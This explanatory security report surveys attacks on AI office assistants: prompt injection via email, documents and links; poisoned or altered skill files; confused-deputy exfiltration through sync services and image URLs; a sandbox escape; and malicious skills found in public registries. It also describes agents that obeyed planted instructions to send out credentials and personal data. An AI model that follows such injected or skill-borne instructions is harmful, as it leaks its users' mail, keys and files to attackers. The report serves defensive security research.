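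Some traffic may not pass through the filter. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Claude Cowork's network controls don't cover its web search and web fetch tools. Anthropic documents this, but the Alliance considers it easy to miss.

The logs are also little help afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text causes an agent to send data out, the log records a successful, authorised API call. An investigator searching for connections to unfamiliar servers will therefore find none.

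### A document check that opened a channel to the attacker

Microsoft intended to block network access from Copilot Cowork's sandbox, so the sandbox had no comparable list for an attacker to exploit. PromptArmor found a way around the block with a skill for checking documents. An employee attaches a contract and a proposal and asks Cowork to find inconsistencies between them, using a skill the employee found online. Cowork runs several scripts that come with the skill and gives the employee a full report on the two documents, but one of the scripts also connects the sandbox to the attacker.

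Cowork keeps some files outside the sandbox, such as the finished documents it gives the employee. A synchronisation service, which runs outside the sandbox and has internet access, copies files between this storage and the sandbox. The service accepts a web address for the file it should copy, and the malicious script gave it addresses on the attacker's server.

This let information travel both ways. The attacker's server could respond with a file of commands, which the service copied into the sandbox and the script ran. To return the results, the script requested another file and included the results in its web address. The file did not need to exist, because the attacker could read the address in the server's log, as with the image addresses in the Teams leak.

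The script checked for new commands every couple of seconds, so the attacker could look at one result before deciding what to ask for next. The Claude Cowork attacker, by contrast, had to write all the instructions in advance and received one file. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker lists the employee's Outlook messages and then retrieves a complete email thread about a business deal. The same access covered SharePoint files, Teams, data from connected plugins and the session's chat history. PromptArmor adds that an attacker could have installed more malware or deleted the script to remove the evidence.

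The data the attacker could take depended on what each sandbox could reach. Claude Cowork's virtual machine limited the loss to the connected folder. Code in Copilot Cowork's sandbox could reach the employee's Microsoft 365 data and plugins, so one outbound connection was enough to expose most of what the employee could open.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists call the flaw in the synchronisation service a confused deputy, which means that someone without the authority to do something can get a program that has it to act for them. The classic example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable application. The compiler has permission to write to the computer's billing records. A user without that permission tells it to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records. The operating system allows this because it checks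 only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

In Copilot Cowork, the sandbox blocked the script from connecting directly to the internet. However, the synchronisation service had its own network access and contacted an address the script supplied, so the script did not need a direct connection.

The server that connects Cowork to Outlook and SharePoint was also a deputy, because it handles requests with the employee's delegated permission. Microsoft provided it for the assistant's work, but a third-party script in the same sandbox could also call it and receive the employee's mail. PromptArmor's *Skill Accesses Deepseek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt-out* describes a related problem with the connection that Cowork uses to reach language models. A skill sent an organisation's data to a DeepSeek model that the organisation had not enabled. The skill needed no API key, because the employee's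 Cowork session already provided the authorisation. The model appeared to run on Microsoft's cloud, so this was a failure of the organisation's controls rather than a theft, but it shows that skills could use connections that Microsoft had set up for the agent.

In the Claude Cowork attack, the confused deputy was Claude rather than Anthropic's API. Claude had the user's access to the folder and used it on a stranger's instructions. The API stored a file in the account whose key came with the request, as it does for every customer.

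The usual remedy is to tie the deputy's authority to each request. The synchronisation service could, for example, have required a permission for one file in the employee's storage instead of accepting any web address. Restricting the service to Microsoft's storage domains would have been weaker, because attackers can rent storage from Microsoft too, and could have repeated the mistake in Anthropic's domain list.

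In both products, the weak point was a part the vendor had built around the sandbox. Anthropic says its own custom filter failed, while the virtual machine technology, which many others use and test, held up. PromptArmor did not need to break out of Copilot Cowork's sandbox either.

### Persuading a model and running code

The Claude Cowork attack could succeed only if Claude followed the planted instruction to upload the file, which becomes less likely as models get better at resisting such instructions. Anthropic reports that on one of Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt the attack over 100 attempts.

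That resistance depends on where the instruction seems to come from. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, its safeguards in the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the request. A downloaded skill may get some of the same trust because the user chose to install it.

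The Copilot Cowork attack required much less of the model. Cowork only had to run a script that came with the skill, for the task the employee had requested. The script then did what its author had programmed, and the model's training could no longer affect it. A more capable or cautious model would have helped only if it had read the code first and declined to run it. The tests by Ning and colleagues showed that agents often run scripts without reading them.

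Reading the script would also have revealed only part of the attack, because the commands that opened the employee's mail came later from the attacker's server and did not have to be in the skill. A programmer might well have been suspicious of code that fetches commands from an outside address and runs them. An employee who wanted to check a contract against a proposal would probably not have read it, and had no reason to, since the report was correct.

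The script read mail and then requested a file from the synchronisation service. Neither action needed approval, so the script could take data without triggering the approval requests that the Microsoft application card describes as Cowork's primary safety mechanism.

According to the same card, users can pause or cancel Cowork at any time if it is heading in the wrong direction. PromptArmor found that clicking the stop button did not end the attack. The button ended the agent's turn, but processes already running in the background of the sandbox continued, and so did the exchange with the attacker. An employee who became suspicious and clicked stop could reasonably have thought the danger was over. PromptArmor does not say how long the sandbox kept running after that.

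The distinction is not absolute, because Claude also ran a command when it uploaded the loan estimate. But that command was in Claude's context, so Claude could examine it and refuse to run it, as it did with several of Rehberger's attempts. For bundled code, protection has to come from limits on what the sandbox and the services around it allow.

### From report to fix

PromptArmor reported the synchronisation flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, eight days after Copilot Cowork's general release. Microsoft asked for more information on 24 July, indicated by 3 August that it was developing a fix, and confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem. PromptArmor does not describe what Microsoft changed, so it is unclear whether the stop button now ends background processes, or whether a skill's script can still call the server that provides mail and files.

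The synchronisation flaw may not have been the only one of its kind. In its May article on the Teams leak, PromptArmor said it had already told Microsoft about a vulnerability that let data leave Copilot Cowork's sandbox directly. This could be the synchronisation flaw, but the article appeared weeks before the report of 24 June, and PromptArmor has not connected the two. If they are separate, Microsoft's confirmation in August covers only the flaw reported in June.

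## A skill file replaced inside the victim's own OneDrive

At the AltSecCON 2026 conference, a speaker from the security company Altered Security demonstrated an attack on Copilot Cowork. The attacker rewrote a skill the employee already used, then collected the results from the employee's own OneDrive. Unlike PromptArmor's attacks on Copilot Cowork, this one required neither an employee to upload a stranger's skill nor a way to send data out. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) summarises the talk, "Poisoning Copilot Cowork: Reworking Trust in AI Agents".

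### From a phishing link to a credit card number

The victim is Elizabeth Wilson, the fictional new finance chief of a fast-food chain. Every morning she has Cowork summarise the top ten newsletters in her private Gmail account, using a skill called "Gmail Daily Summary". The skill reaches Gmail through a connector from a marketplace plugin that nobody in the IT department knows about.

Cowork stores custom skills and task results in the user's OneDrive, under Documents/Cowork. The attacker got into Wilson's OneDrive without using a skill, through consent phishing, which tricks people into authorising access instead of revealing a password. Wilson followed a fake HR link and handed over a sign-in code, which the attacker exchanged for access tokens. The first token was for Copilot and allowed very little. But some Microsoft apps share sign-ins, so the attacker could also obtain a token for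 Teams, which had far broader permissions, including access to OneDrive.

The attacker then read the 523-byte skill file and replaced it. The new version still produced the newsletter summary, but it also instructed Cowork to add personal data from the mailbox and save the result as a file. When Wilson next ran the skill, Cowork saved the file in her OneDrive, where the attacker opened it. It contained her Gmail address, her home address, her husband's name, a Netflix password she shared with her father, temporary login details for her new job and a credit card number from an email.

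The attacker never had access to Gmail. Cowork read the mail using the authorisation Wilson had given the connector, so Cowork was a confused deputy, as Claude had been in the file-upload attack.

### Why Cowork did not have to send anything

Cowork copied data from Gmail, which the attacker could not open, to a file in the victim's OneDrive, which the attacker then downloaded with the stolen token. The attack did not use Cowork's ability to send data out, which is one of Willison's three conditions for a leak. Blocking remote images, cutting off the sandbox's network access or requiring approval for every message would not have stopped it.

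According to Heil, the agent reasoned that it was within its guardrails because it wrote the data only to the user's own OneDrive and did not share it publicly. Cowork's exception for messages to oneself relied on a similar assumption that a user's own destinations are safe. Wilson's OneDrive was unsafe because someone else could already read her files.

Microsoft's application card for Cowork is inconsistent about whether the assistant should ask before it writes a file. One passage lists "modifying files" among the sensitive actions that need approval, while another lists only sending, posting and scheduling. Saving a new file may not count as modifying one, and in the demonstration Cowork saved its output by default. Asking for approval before every save would interrupt most document work, and employees would soon approve the requests without reading them.

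Wilson could have noticed the theft, because Cowork lists the files it creates in a side panel. If she had opened the result, she would have found her own credit card number, but someone who only wanted the morning's newsletters might not look. Microsoft says Cowork also displays the sensitivity labels of the files and emails it uses, but messages in a private Gmail account would not normally carry a company's labels.

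### What the skill added to a compromised account

The attacker could already read Wilson's OneDrive before altering the skill, and the Teams token probably gave them access to other Microsoft 365 data as well. The table shows what the altered skill changed.

| | Stolen token alone | Stolen token and altered skill |
|---|---|---|
| Files in OneDrive | The attacker can read them | No change |
| Private Gmail | Out of reach | The attacker gets data from it whenever Wilson runs the skill |
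| After IT revokes the stolen access | The theft ends | Cowork keeps copying data to OneDrive, but the attacker cannot collect it there |

The attacker mainly gained access to a service outside Microsoft 365. The speaker demonstrated the method only with Gmail, but it could presumably also work on business services that employees connect to Cowork, such as Atlassian's and monday.com's project tools, for which Microsoft lists plugins. An attacker who could open Cowork as Wilson might have just asked it for her Gmail data, so the altered skill is most useful when the attacker has stolen access to an employee's files but not to the assistant.

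Heil recommends that organisations discourage private connectors such as Gmail and let only administrators approve connectors. In this case, without the Gmail connector, the skill would have given the attacker little that they could not already get.

The altered skill file stays in its folder, so it can keep affecting Cowork across conversations. Cowork's own memory does not carry over between conversations, which prevents attackers from using it to plant lasting instructions, as others have done with other assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

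This persistence is limited because the attacker needs continued access to OneDrive to collect each day's results. However, revoking the tokens and changing the password would not restore the original skill. If the altered skill could also send data out, for example through image addresses as in PromptArmor's Teams attack, the theft could continue after IT believed they had stopped it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated that combination, but the possibility is a good reason to inspect the skills folder after any account compromise.

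The method also helped conceal the theft. Wilson still got her newsletter summary, and Google's records would presumably show only the connector's usual access, with no sign-in from an unfamiliar device. But the attacker had to use stolen tokens to change the skill and to fetch the results, and a security team might have spotted either step in Microsoft 365's logs.

### The limits the speaker named

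The speaker said that building a working poisoned skill took a lot of trial and error. Heil gives no success rate and does not name the model, so the result is hard to compare with PromptArmor's trials. But an attacker can do most of the trial and error on their own copy of Cowork and replace the victim's file only once they have a working version.

The attack worked for roughly two months. It is unclear whether Microsoft then changed something that stopped it, or whether Heil had only been testing for that long. Heil also mentioned that Microsoft is introducing Enterprise Data Protection in Cowork. This is a set of privacy and security commitments covering customers' data in Copilot, and Heil does not explain how it would prevent someone from altering a skill.

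The attack has no CVE, the identifier given to a publicly catalogued software vulnerability. It combined known techniques with features that mostly worked as Microsoft had designed them. By contrast, when the security company Varonis found a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak data, Microsoft patched it under CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Administrators can look up a CVE to check whether the vendor has fixed it, but they have nothing comparable to track for the altered skill and have to reduce the risk through their own settings and monitoring.

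### Who else can write to the skills folder

Phishing is one way to get write access to the folder, but legitimate software also writes to it. *Upload Cowork Skills to your OneDrive* (Bullock, 2026) provides a script that signs in to SharePoint, finds a user's OneDrive, creates the skill folder if necessary and uploads the file. The upload requires no confirmation in Cowork, because OneDrive stores a skill like any other file.

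An experimental feature in APM, Microsoft's package manager for AI agents, finds the user's local OneDrive folder and writes skill files there, which OneDrive then copies to the cloud. Malware that can change the user's documents could therefore also write Cowork's instructions, without stealing a Microsoft token. A colleague with permission to edit the folder could also change a skill.

Cowork can also write there. It has a built-in skill for creating and editing custom skills in conversation, so an injected instruction might get it to alter one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, but other parts of Copilot have written planted instructions into users' files. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hidden text in a Word document made Copilot change a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file, where it could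 affect the next document. Two fixes from Microsoft had not closed the underlying flaw.

Real attackers already use the general method. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report in which the security company Check Point found that attackers had begun planting configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next.

Copilot in Excel now also reads skills from OneDrive, and Microsoft's *Use OneDrive stored user defined custom skills in PowerPoint Copilot (web)* (2026) announced the same for PowerPoint on the web, with a rollout from late July that required no action by administrators. Excel's one check of a skill's identity is to skip the skill if its folder's name differs from the name in SKILL.md (Microsoft, *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks*). An attacker who replaces the instructions but keeps the name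 would pass this check.

Microsoft's security staff take a stricter view of skills in *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), which covers an agent that organisations host themselves. It equates skills with code and warns that the agent can download and run them with whatever credentials it has. Companies commonly restrict who can change the programs on their computers, but a Cowork skill, which can direct an agent with access to years of mail, has only the protection of an ordinary document.

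### Signatures, version history and protected storage

A digital signature is a code computed from a file and a secret key. Software can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. If Cowork had accepted only signed skills, it would have rejected the attacker's replacement unless the attacker could sign it.

That condition is hard to meet for skills that employees write themselves. If Cowork signed every file saved from Wilson's account, it would also sign the attacker's version, because the attacker was using her account. Signing would have to require something the stolen token did not provide, such as a fresh confirmation on Wilson's phone or approval by a second person. The signature would also have to cover the scripts and reference files in the folder, or an attacker could change one of those instead of SKILL.md.

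Even then, a valid signature proves only who approved the file and that it has not changed, so a skill that was malicious from the start could carry one. The signature also would not cover the tools that a skill uses on a connector's server. SmarterArticles recounts a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which an MCP server first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description so that the assistant sent a user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker.

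More simply, Cowork could store a fingerprint of each skill outside OneDrive. This is a short value computed from the file, and in practice any edit changes it. Cowork could then warn the user that a skill had changed since its last run. Wilson would have known that she hadn't edited hers. For a scheduled task, Cowork would have to wait for the user's answer before running the new version. The warning would also help against the two-stage attacks that Ning and colleagues tested, in which one task alters a skill's files and a later task does the damage. Microsoft's *Customize Copilot Cowork* explains how users can edit a skill, download it or open it in OneDrive, but mentions neither signatures nor a warning about changes.

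OneDrive's version history helps mainly after an attack, when an investigator can compare versions, find out when the skill changed and restore the original. It doesn't stop Cowork from loading the altered version, and it would probably attribute the edit to Wilson, because the attacker acted as her. Users may not know where to find their skill files. In May 2026, surfer175 (2026) complained in *Location of custom skills*, a post on Microsoft's forum, that Cowork reported saving their skills in OneDrive but they could not find the files there.

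Heil advises organisations to monitor the Cowork folder for changes to skill files, and to manage skills like code, with owners, reviews and change tracking. Monitoring could catch this attack without any change to Cowork. Alerting on every edit would produce many false alarms, since users, Cowork and installation tools all make legitimate changes. An edit from an unfamiliar device or app would be a better signal. Heil also passes on the speaker's advice to test agents with PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for automated prompt-injection tests. These tests can show how readily an agent follows a malicious skill, but they can't detect that someone has replaced a skill file.

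If Cowork had loaded skills only from protected storage that ordinary OneDrive permissions could not change, the Teams token would not have been enough to replace the file. Changes would have to go through Cowork or an administrator. Cowork would need to confirm each edit with the user outside the conversation, because otherwise an injected instruction could still cause Cowork to make the change. Employees could no longer conveniently edit a skill as a text file in a synchronised folder, and tools such as Bullock's script and APM would need a new way to install skills.

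Microsoft could limit that drawback by protecting only skills that use connectors or run on a schedule. A skill that only sets a report's layout could stay in OneDrive, as long as Cowork did not let it open Gmail after someone rewrote it.

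## File theft from assistants without a third-party extension

Protecting Cowork's skill files would have stopped the attack on Elizabeth Wilson, but attackers can reach the same kinds of data without using a skill. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published five attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT that needed no third-party extension. The attacker's text arrived in an email, a document or a link, and the data left through the vendors' own features.

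| Attack | Way in | What the victim did | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | An email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | An image address, relayed by a Teams service | Microsoft, before publication (CVE-2025-32711) |
| AgentFlayer (August 2025) | A shared document | Asked ChatGPT to work with the document | An image address on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage | OpenAI, before publication |
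| SearchLeak (June 2026) | A link to a Microsoft site | Clicked once | An image address, relayed by Bing | Microsoft, before publication (CVE-2026-42824) |
| ChatMate (August 2026) | A document | Asked Copilot about the document | A live connection from code that had escaped its sandbox | Microsoft lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32193 |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | An email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Bing, a generated file, or code in the sandbox | Microsoft, between 17 September and 15 November |

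### EchoLeak and the defences it passed

EchoLeak let an outsider take data from an employee's Copilot by sending the employee one email. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Security built the attack.

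Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mail, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context. The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked about a subject it seemed to cover. Copilot would rarely retrieve an email on a single subject, so Aim wrote a long one with sections on many everyday subjects, such as onboarding and leave. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

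Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, was supposed to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. Aim's email got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing them.

The last barrier was a list of domains from which the Copilot web page could load images. One entry was a Teams service that fetched content from whatever address it received. The employee's browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The Teams service was a confused deputy, like the synchronisation service that PromptArmor later exploited in Copilot Cowork.

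Ravia writes that the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. But a web address can hold only a short passage, so a long document would have been hard to steal this way. PromptArmor's Teams leak avoided that limit by sending download links instead of text.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025. In Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss says that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and that further problems were found in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to how new the flaw was. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the exploit worked on a product in commercial use, since Microsoft said that no customers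 had been affected.

### Shared documents and a link

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT called AgentFlayer. The victim had linked ChatGPT to Google Drive through OpenAI's own connector. The attacker shared a document with the victim that contained hidden instructions. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise the document, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions instead, searched the Drive for API keys and put them in the address of an image.

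OpenAI checked image addresses before ChatGPT displayed them, but the check accepted addresses on Azure, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests. Claude Cowork's domain list later failed for the same reason. OpenAI blocked the technique in ChatGPT after Zenity reported it. Reviewing the Google Drive connector beforehand would have revealed nothing malicious, because the connector searched the Drive as OpenAI had designed it to.

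In Taler (2026), *SearchLeak*, the security company Varonis describes an attack that used a link to Microsoft's own website with a search query inside it. Copilot's enterprise search received the query as if the employee had typed it, and treated it as an instruction. The attacker therefore did not need a document, and the text did not have to turn up in a search or pass for harmless outside content.

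Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found in an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved domains, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

In Taler's worked example, the attack steals the subject line of an email, which can contain a sign-in code. Taler adds that the attack could also have reached files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because the search covers them. That is a reasonable inference, but the example does not show a file being stolen.

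Ratings of SearchLeak's severity differed. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the basis that it needed no user action. Varonis called it critical. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

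Varonis had used the same kind of link against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft received a report of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have extra safeguards.

The ChatMate attack also began with a document containing hidden text. Lahav (2026) explains in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that when an employee asked Copilot about the document, Copilot ran code that escaped its isolated sandbox and connected to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the employee's Copilot session, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav, who works for the data security company Rubrik, calls this remote prompt execution.

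PromptArmor's document-checking skill gave an attacker similar live access to Copilot Cowork, but with less effort. Lahav had to disguise the purpose of some code because Copilot would otherwise refuse to run it, and in rare cases Copilot still refused. PromptArmor's script came with the skill, and Cowork ran it as part of the task.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak returned to Copilot the following summer. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click attacks. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email and waits until Copilot retrieves it to answer an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks.

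One attack used Bing to relay confidential text to the attacker. Copilot included an image in its answer, with the text in the image's address. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's servers passed the text to the attacker. The earlier SearchLeak attack used a similar route but required a click. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak evidently left Bing usable as a relay.

Another attack worked through OneDrive and SharePoint. The attacker's email made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained confidential data. When Microsoft's servers processed the stored file in the background, they sent the data to the attacker. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The data could therefore leak even if the employee noticed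 something odd and closed Copilot.

As in two of the attacks on Cowork, the data first went only to a place that belonged to the employee. It leaked because of what Microsoft's software did with the file afterwards.

The remaining attack sent data directly out of the sandbox where Copilot runs code, although Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. The flaw's severity score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Agents made with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code feature, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that they had the flaw.

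Cato reported the three attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The Bing route therefore stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. When Cato published, two of the three CVE entries were still reserved, so an administrator who looked them up would have found no details.

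Cato's researchers found the weak points by directing AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers could presumably automate the same work, which would make it easier to find a new route whenever Microsoft closes an old one.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. It concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the history partly supports it. Microsoft had known since early 2025 that an email could make Copilot act against its user's interests, and an email could still do so in the summer of 2026. The published accounts of ReLeak do not include the emails' success rate, so they cannot show whether Microsoft's filter had become harder to get past.

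### Injected content and installed instructions

An attacker who plants text in an email depends on the assistant retrieving it. Aim had to cover many subjects in one message to make retrieval likely. A skill's author can instead write a description that matches a task the employee does every week.

A planted email also has to look harmless to a filter for outside text. Ravia proposes a more specific warning sign than suspicious wording, the "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. There is no good reason for a supplier's email to direct an assistant to the recipient's most sensitive files, so software could reasonably block one that does. The same rule would not work for skills, because a weekly recap skill has to direct the assistant to the employee's mail and documents whether or not its author is honest.

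ChatMate showed that a planted document can lead an assistant to run code. The attacker has to get the model to write or accept that code, whereas a skill can include a finished script.

Text planted in an email can persist, as a skill does, because the email stays in the mailbox and Copilot may retrieve it again months later. Planted text can also outlast a conversation by getting into an assistant's memory. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that Varonis had done this to Copilot in an attack called CoSnitch. A skill is still more dependable, because the assistant loads the skill's full instructions each time it selects it.

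An extension can also provide its own route for sending data out. All five attacks without an extension relied on a service or sandbox letting data through by mistake, which a vendor can fix for every customer at once. A malicious connector doesn't rely on such a mistake because it is designed to send data to its publisher. Skills that contain only text have no such route. PromptArmor's Teams leak, for example, depended on remote images, much as EchoLeak did.

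An attacker who uses email doesn't need the victim to install anything. Anyone can send a message to thousands of employees, which can make up for a low success rate. Anthropic reported a 0.1% success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. If each of 1,000 emails independently had that chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that every recipient's assistant retrieves the email and has an open channel for sending files out. Identical emails would also tend to succeed or fail together, and a mass mailing is easier to notice than a single message. Still, a skill cannot spread this way, because an employee or administrator has to add it first.

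### Are extensions a distraction?

These attacks needed no third-party extension, so one could argue that the underlying weakness is prompt injection and that worrying about extensions is a distraction. Gruss's explanation of EchoLeak supports this view. He told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and he compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads.

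Vetting extensions cannot make an assistant safe. A company that had banned every third-party extension would still have been exposed to EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak. Several of the poisoned skills also sent data out in the same ways as the attacks that used emails and links. If Microsoft stopped its services from contacting arbitrary addresses on an assistant's behalf, it would block many attacks of both kinds. Limits on where data may go would also help against both, because they apply regardless of who wrote the instruction.

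However, preventing prompt injection would do little to stop poisoned skills. Gruss wants a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Even if a vendor achieved this perfectly, and its assistant never again obeyed an email or a shared document, the assistant would still obey its skills, including PromptArmor's and the altered one in Wilson's OneDrive, because it would treat them as trusted instructions. Someone would still have to decide which skills to trust and check that nobody had changed them since.

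Different people are also responsible for fixing the two problems. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented EchoLeak, so customers depended on Microsoft to repair it. Customers have more control over extensions, because they can refuse a plugin or remove a connector. Administrators who do this are not neglecting prompt injection, because Microsoft is responsible for redesigning Copilot.

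## Malicious and compromised extensions found in real use

Security researchers carried out the demonstrations against Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Cowork, but criminals have used extensions too. They have published hundreds of malicious skills in public registries, altered an email connector so that it copied messages to its author, and stolen access tokens that legitimate vendors held for their customers. They mostly took passwords, keys and customer records, and rarely took documents.

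### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people run on their own computers. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026 and that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious packages, found that attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised the skills as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading and persuaded users to run commands that installed malware. The malware collected cryptocurrency wallet keys, browser passwords and the SSH credentials that programmers use to log in to servers.

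Most malicious skills on ClawHub relied on a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent installs first because the skill supposedly needs it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found this trick in 607 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills (86.3%). One was named "google-workspace", which could easily appeal to office workers. Its instructions told the agent to download and run another program before starting the task, and once that program was running, the attacker no longer needed the skill.

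The 703 skills came from 50 accounts, but two accounts supplied 569 of them (81%). Guo and colleagues' collection method may exaggerate this concentration. They started with skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for others by the same authors and recovered deleted ones from version histories. They could easily have missed an attacker who published a single skill from a new account. The collection also can't be used to estimate what share of ClawHub's skills were malicious, because the researchers did not draw a random sample.

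### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with whole registries instead of known cases. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills for programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They searched these for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and identified 4,287 candidates.

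The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake API and SSH keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently examined each one and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

The table shows what the malicious skills contained. Many appear in more than one row.

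| Code or instructions to... | Skills | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or outside scripts | 118 | 75.2% |
| Manipulate the agent or gain excessive permissions | 109 | 69.4% |
| Collect passwords, keys or other credentials | 107 | 68.2% |
| Send data out | 90 | 57.3% |
| Hide code or instructions | 25 | 15.9% |
| Search the file system | 12 | 7.6% |

These shares partly reflect a single campaign, because one publisher supplied 85 of the 157 skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand and included a statement that it never transmitted users' credentials, along with instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

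The researchers found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in program code. An attacker therefore needs little programming skill, and a reviewer who checks only the scripts will miss most of the harmful elements.

The true number of malicious skills was probably higher than 157. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that took several sessions to work. At that rate, the test would have missed about 78 such skills among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of those rechecked contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. It is unclear how many of these would have done harm, so the total could be much higher.

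### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184. The table compares five of them.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Later count | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | More than 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.95% |
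| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi and Snyk are security companies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, searched ClawHub with their own analysis program, then ran suspicious skills and checked them by hand. Sources disagree on who produced the later ClawHub count of 824. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes it as Koi's own update, while *ASTELD* credits it to the security company Bitdefender. The highest count, 1,184, comes from another security company, Antiy.

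Much of the variation in the reported share of bad skills depends on what researchers count. In Snyk's collection, 1,467 skills (37%) had at least one security problem and 534 (13%) had a critical one, but Snyk confirmed a malicious payload in only 76 (2%). A security problem can be an honest mistake, such as a carelessly stored password.

The measured share of malicious skills also depends on the date. Koi examined ClawHub when it was small and one campaign had just flooded it. The registry then grew quickly. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that it nearly doubled in 91 days. The malicious share fell as the registry grew, even though researchers found more malicious skills. Results vary between automated scanners too. Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked.

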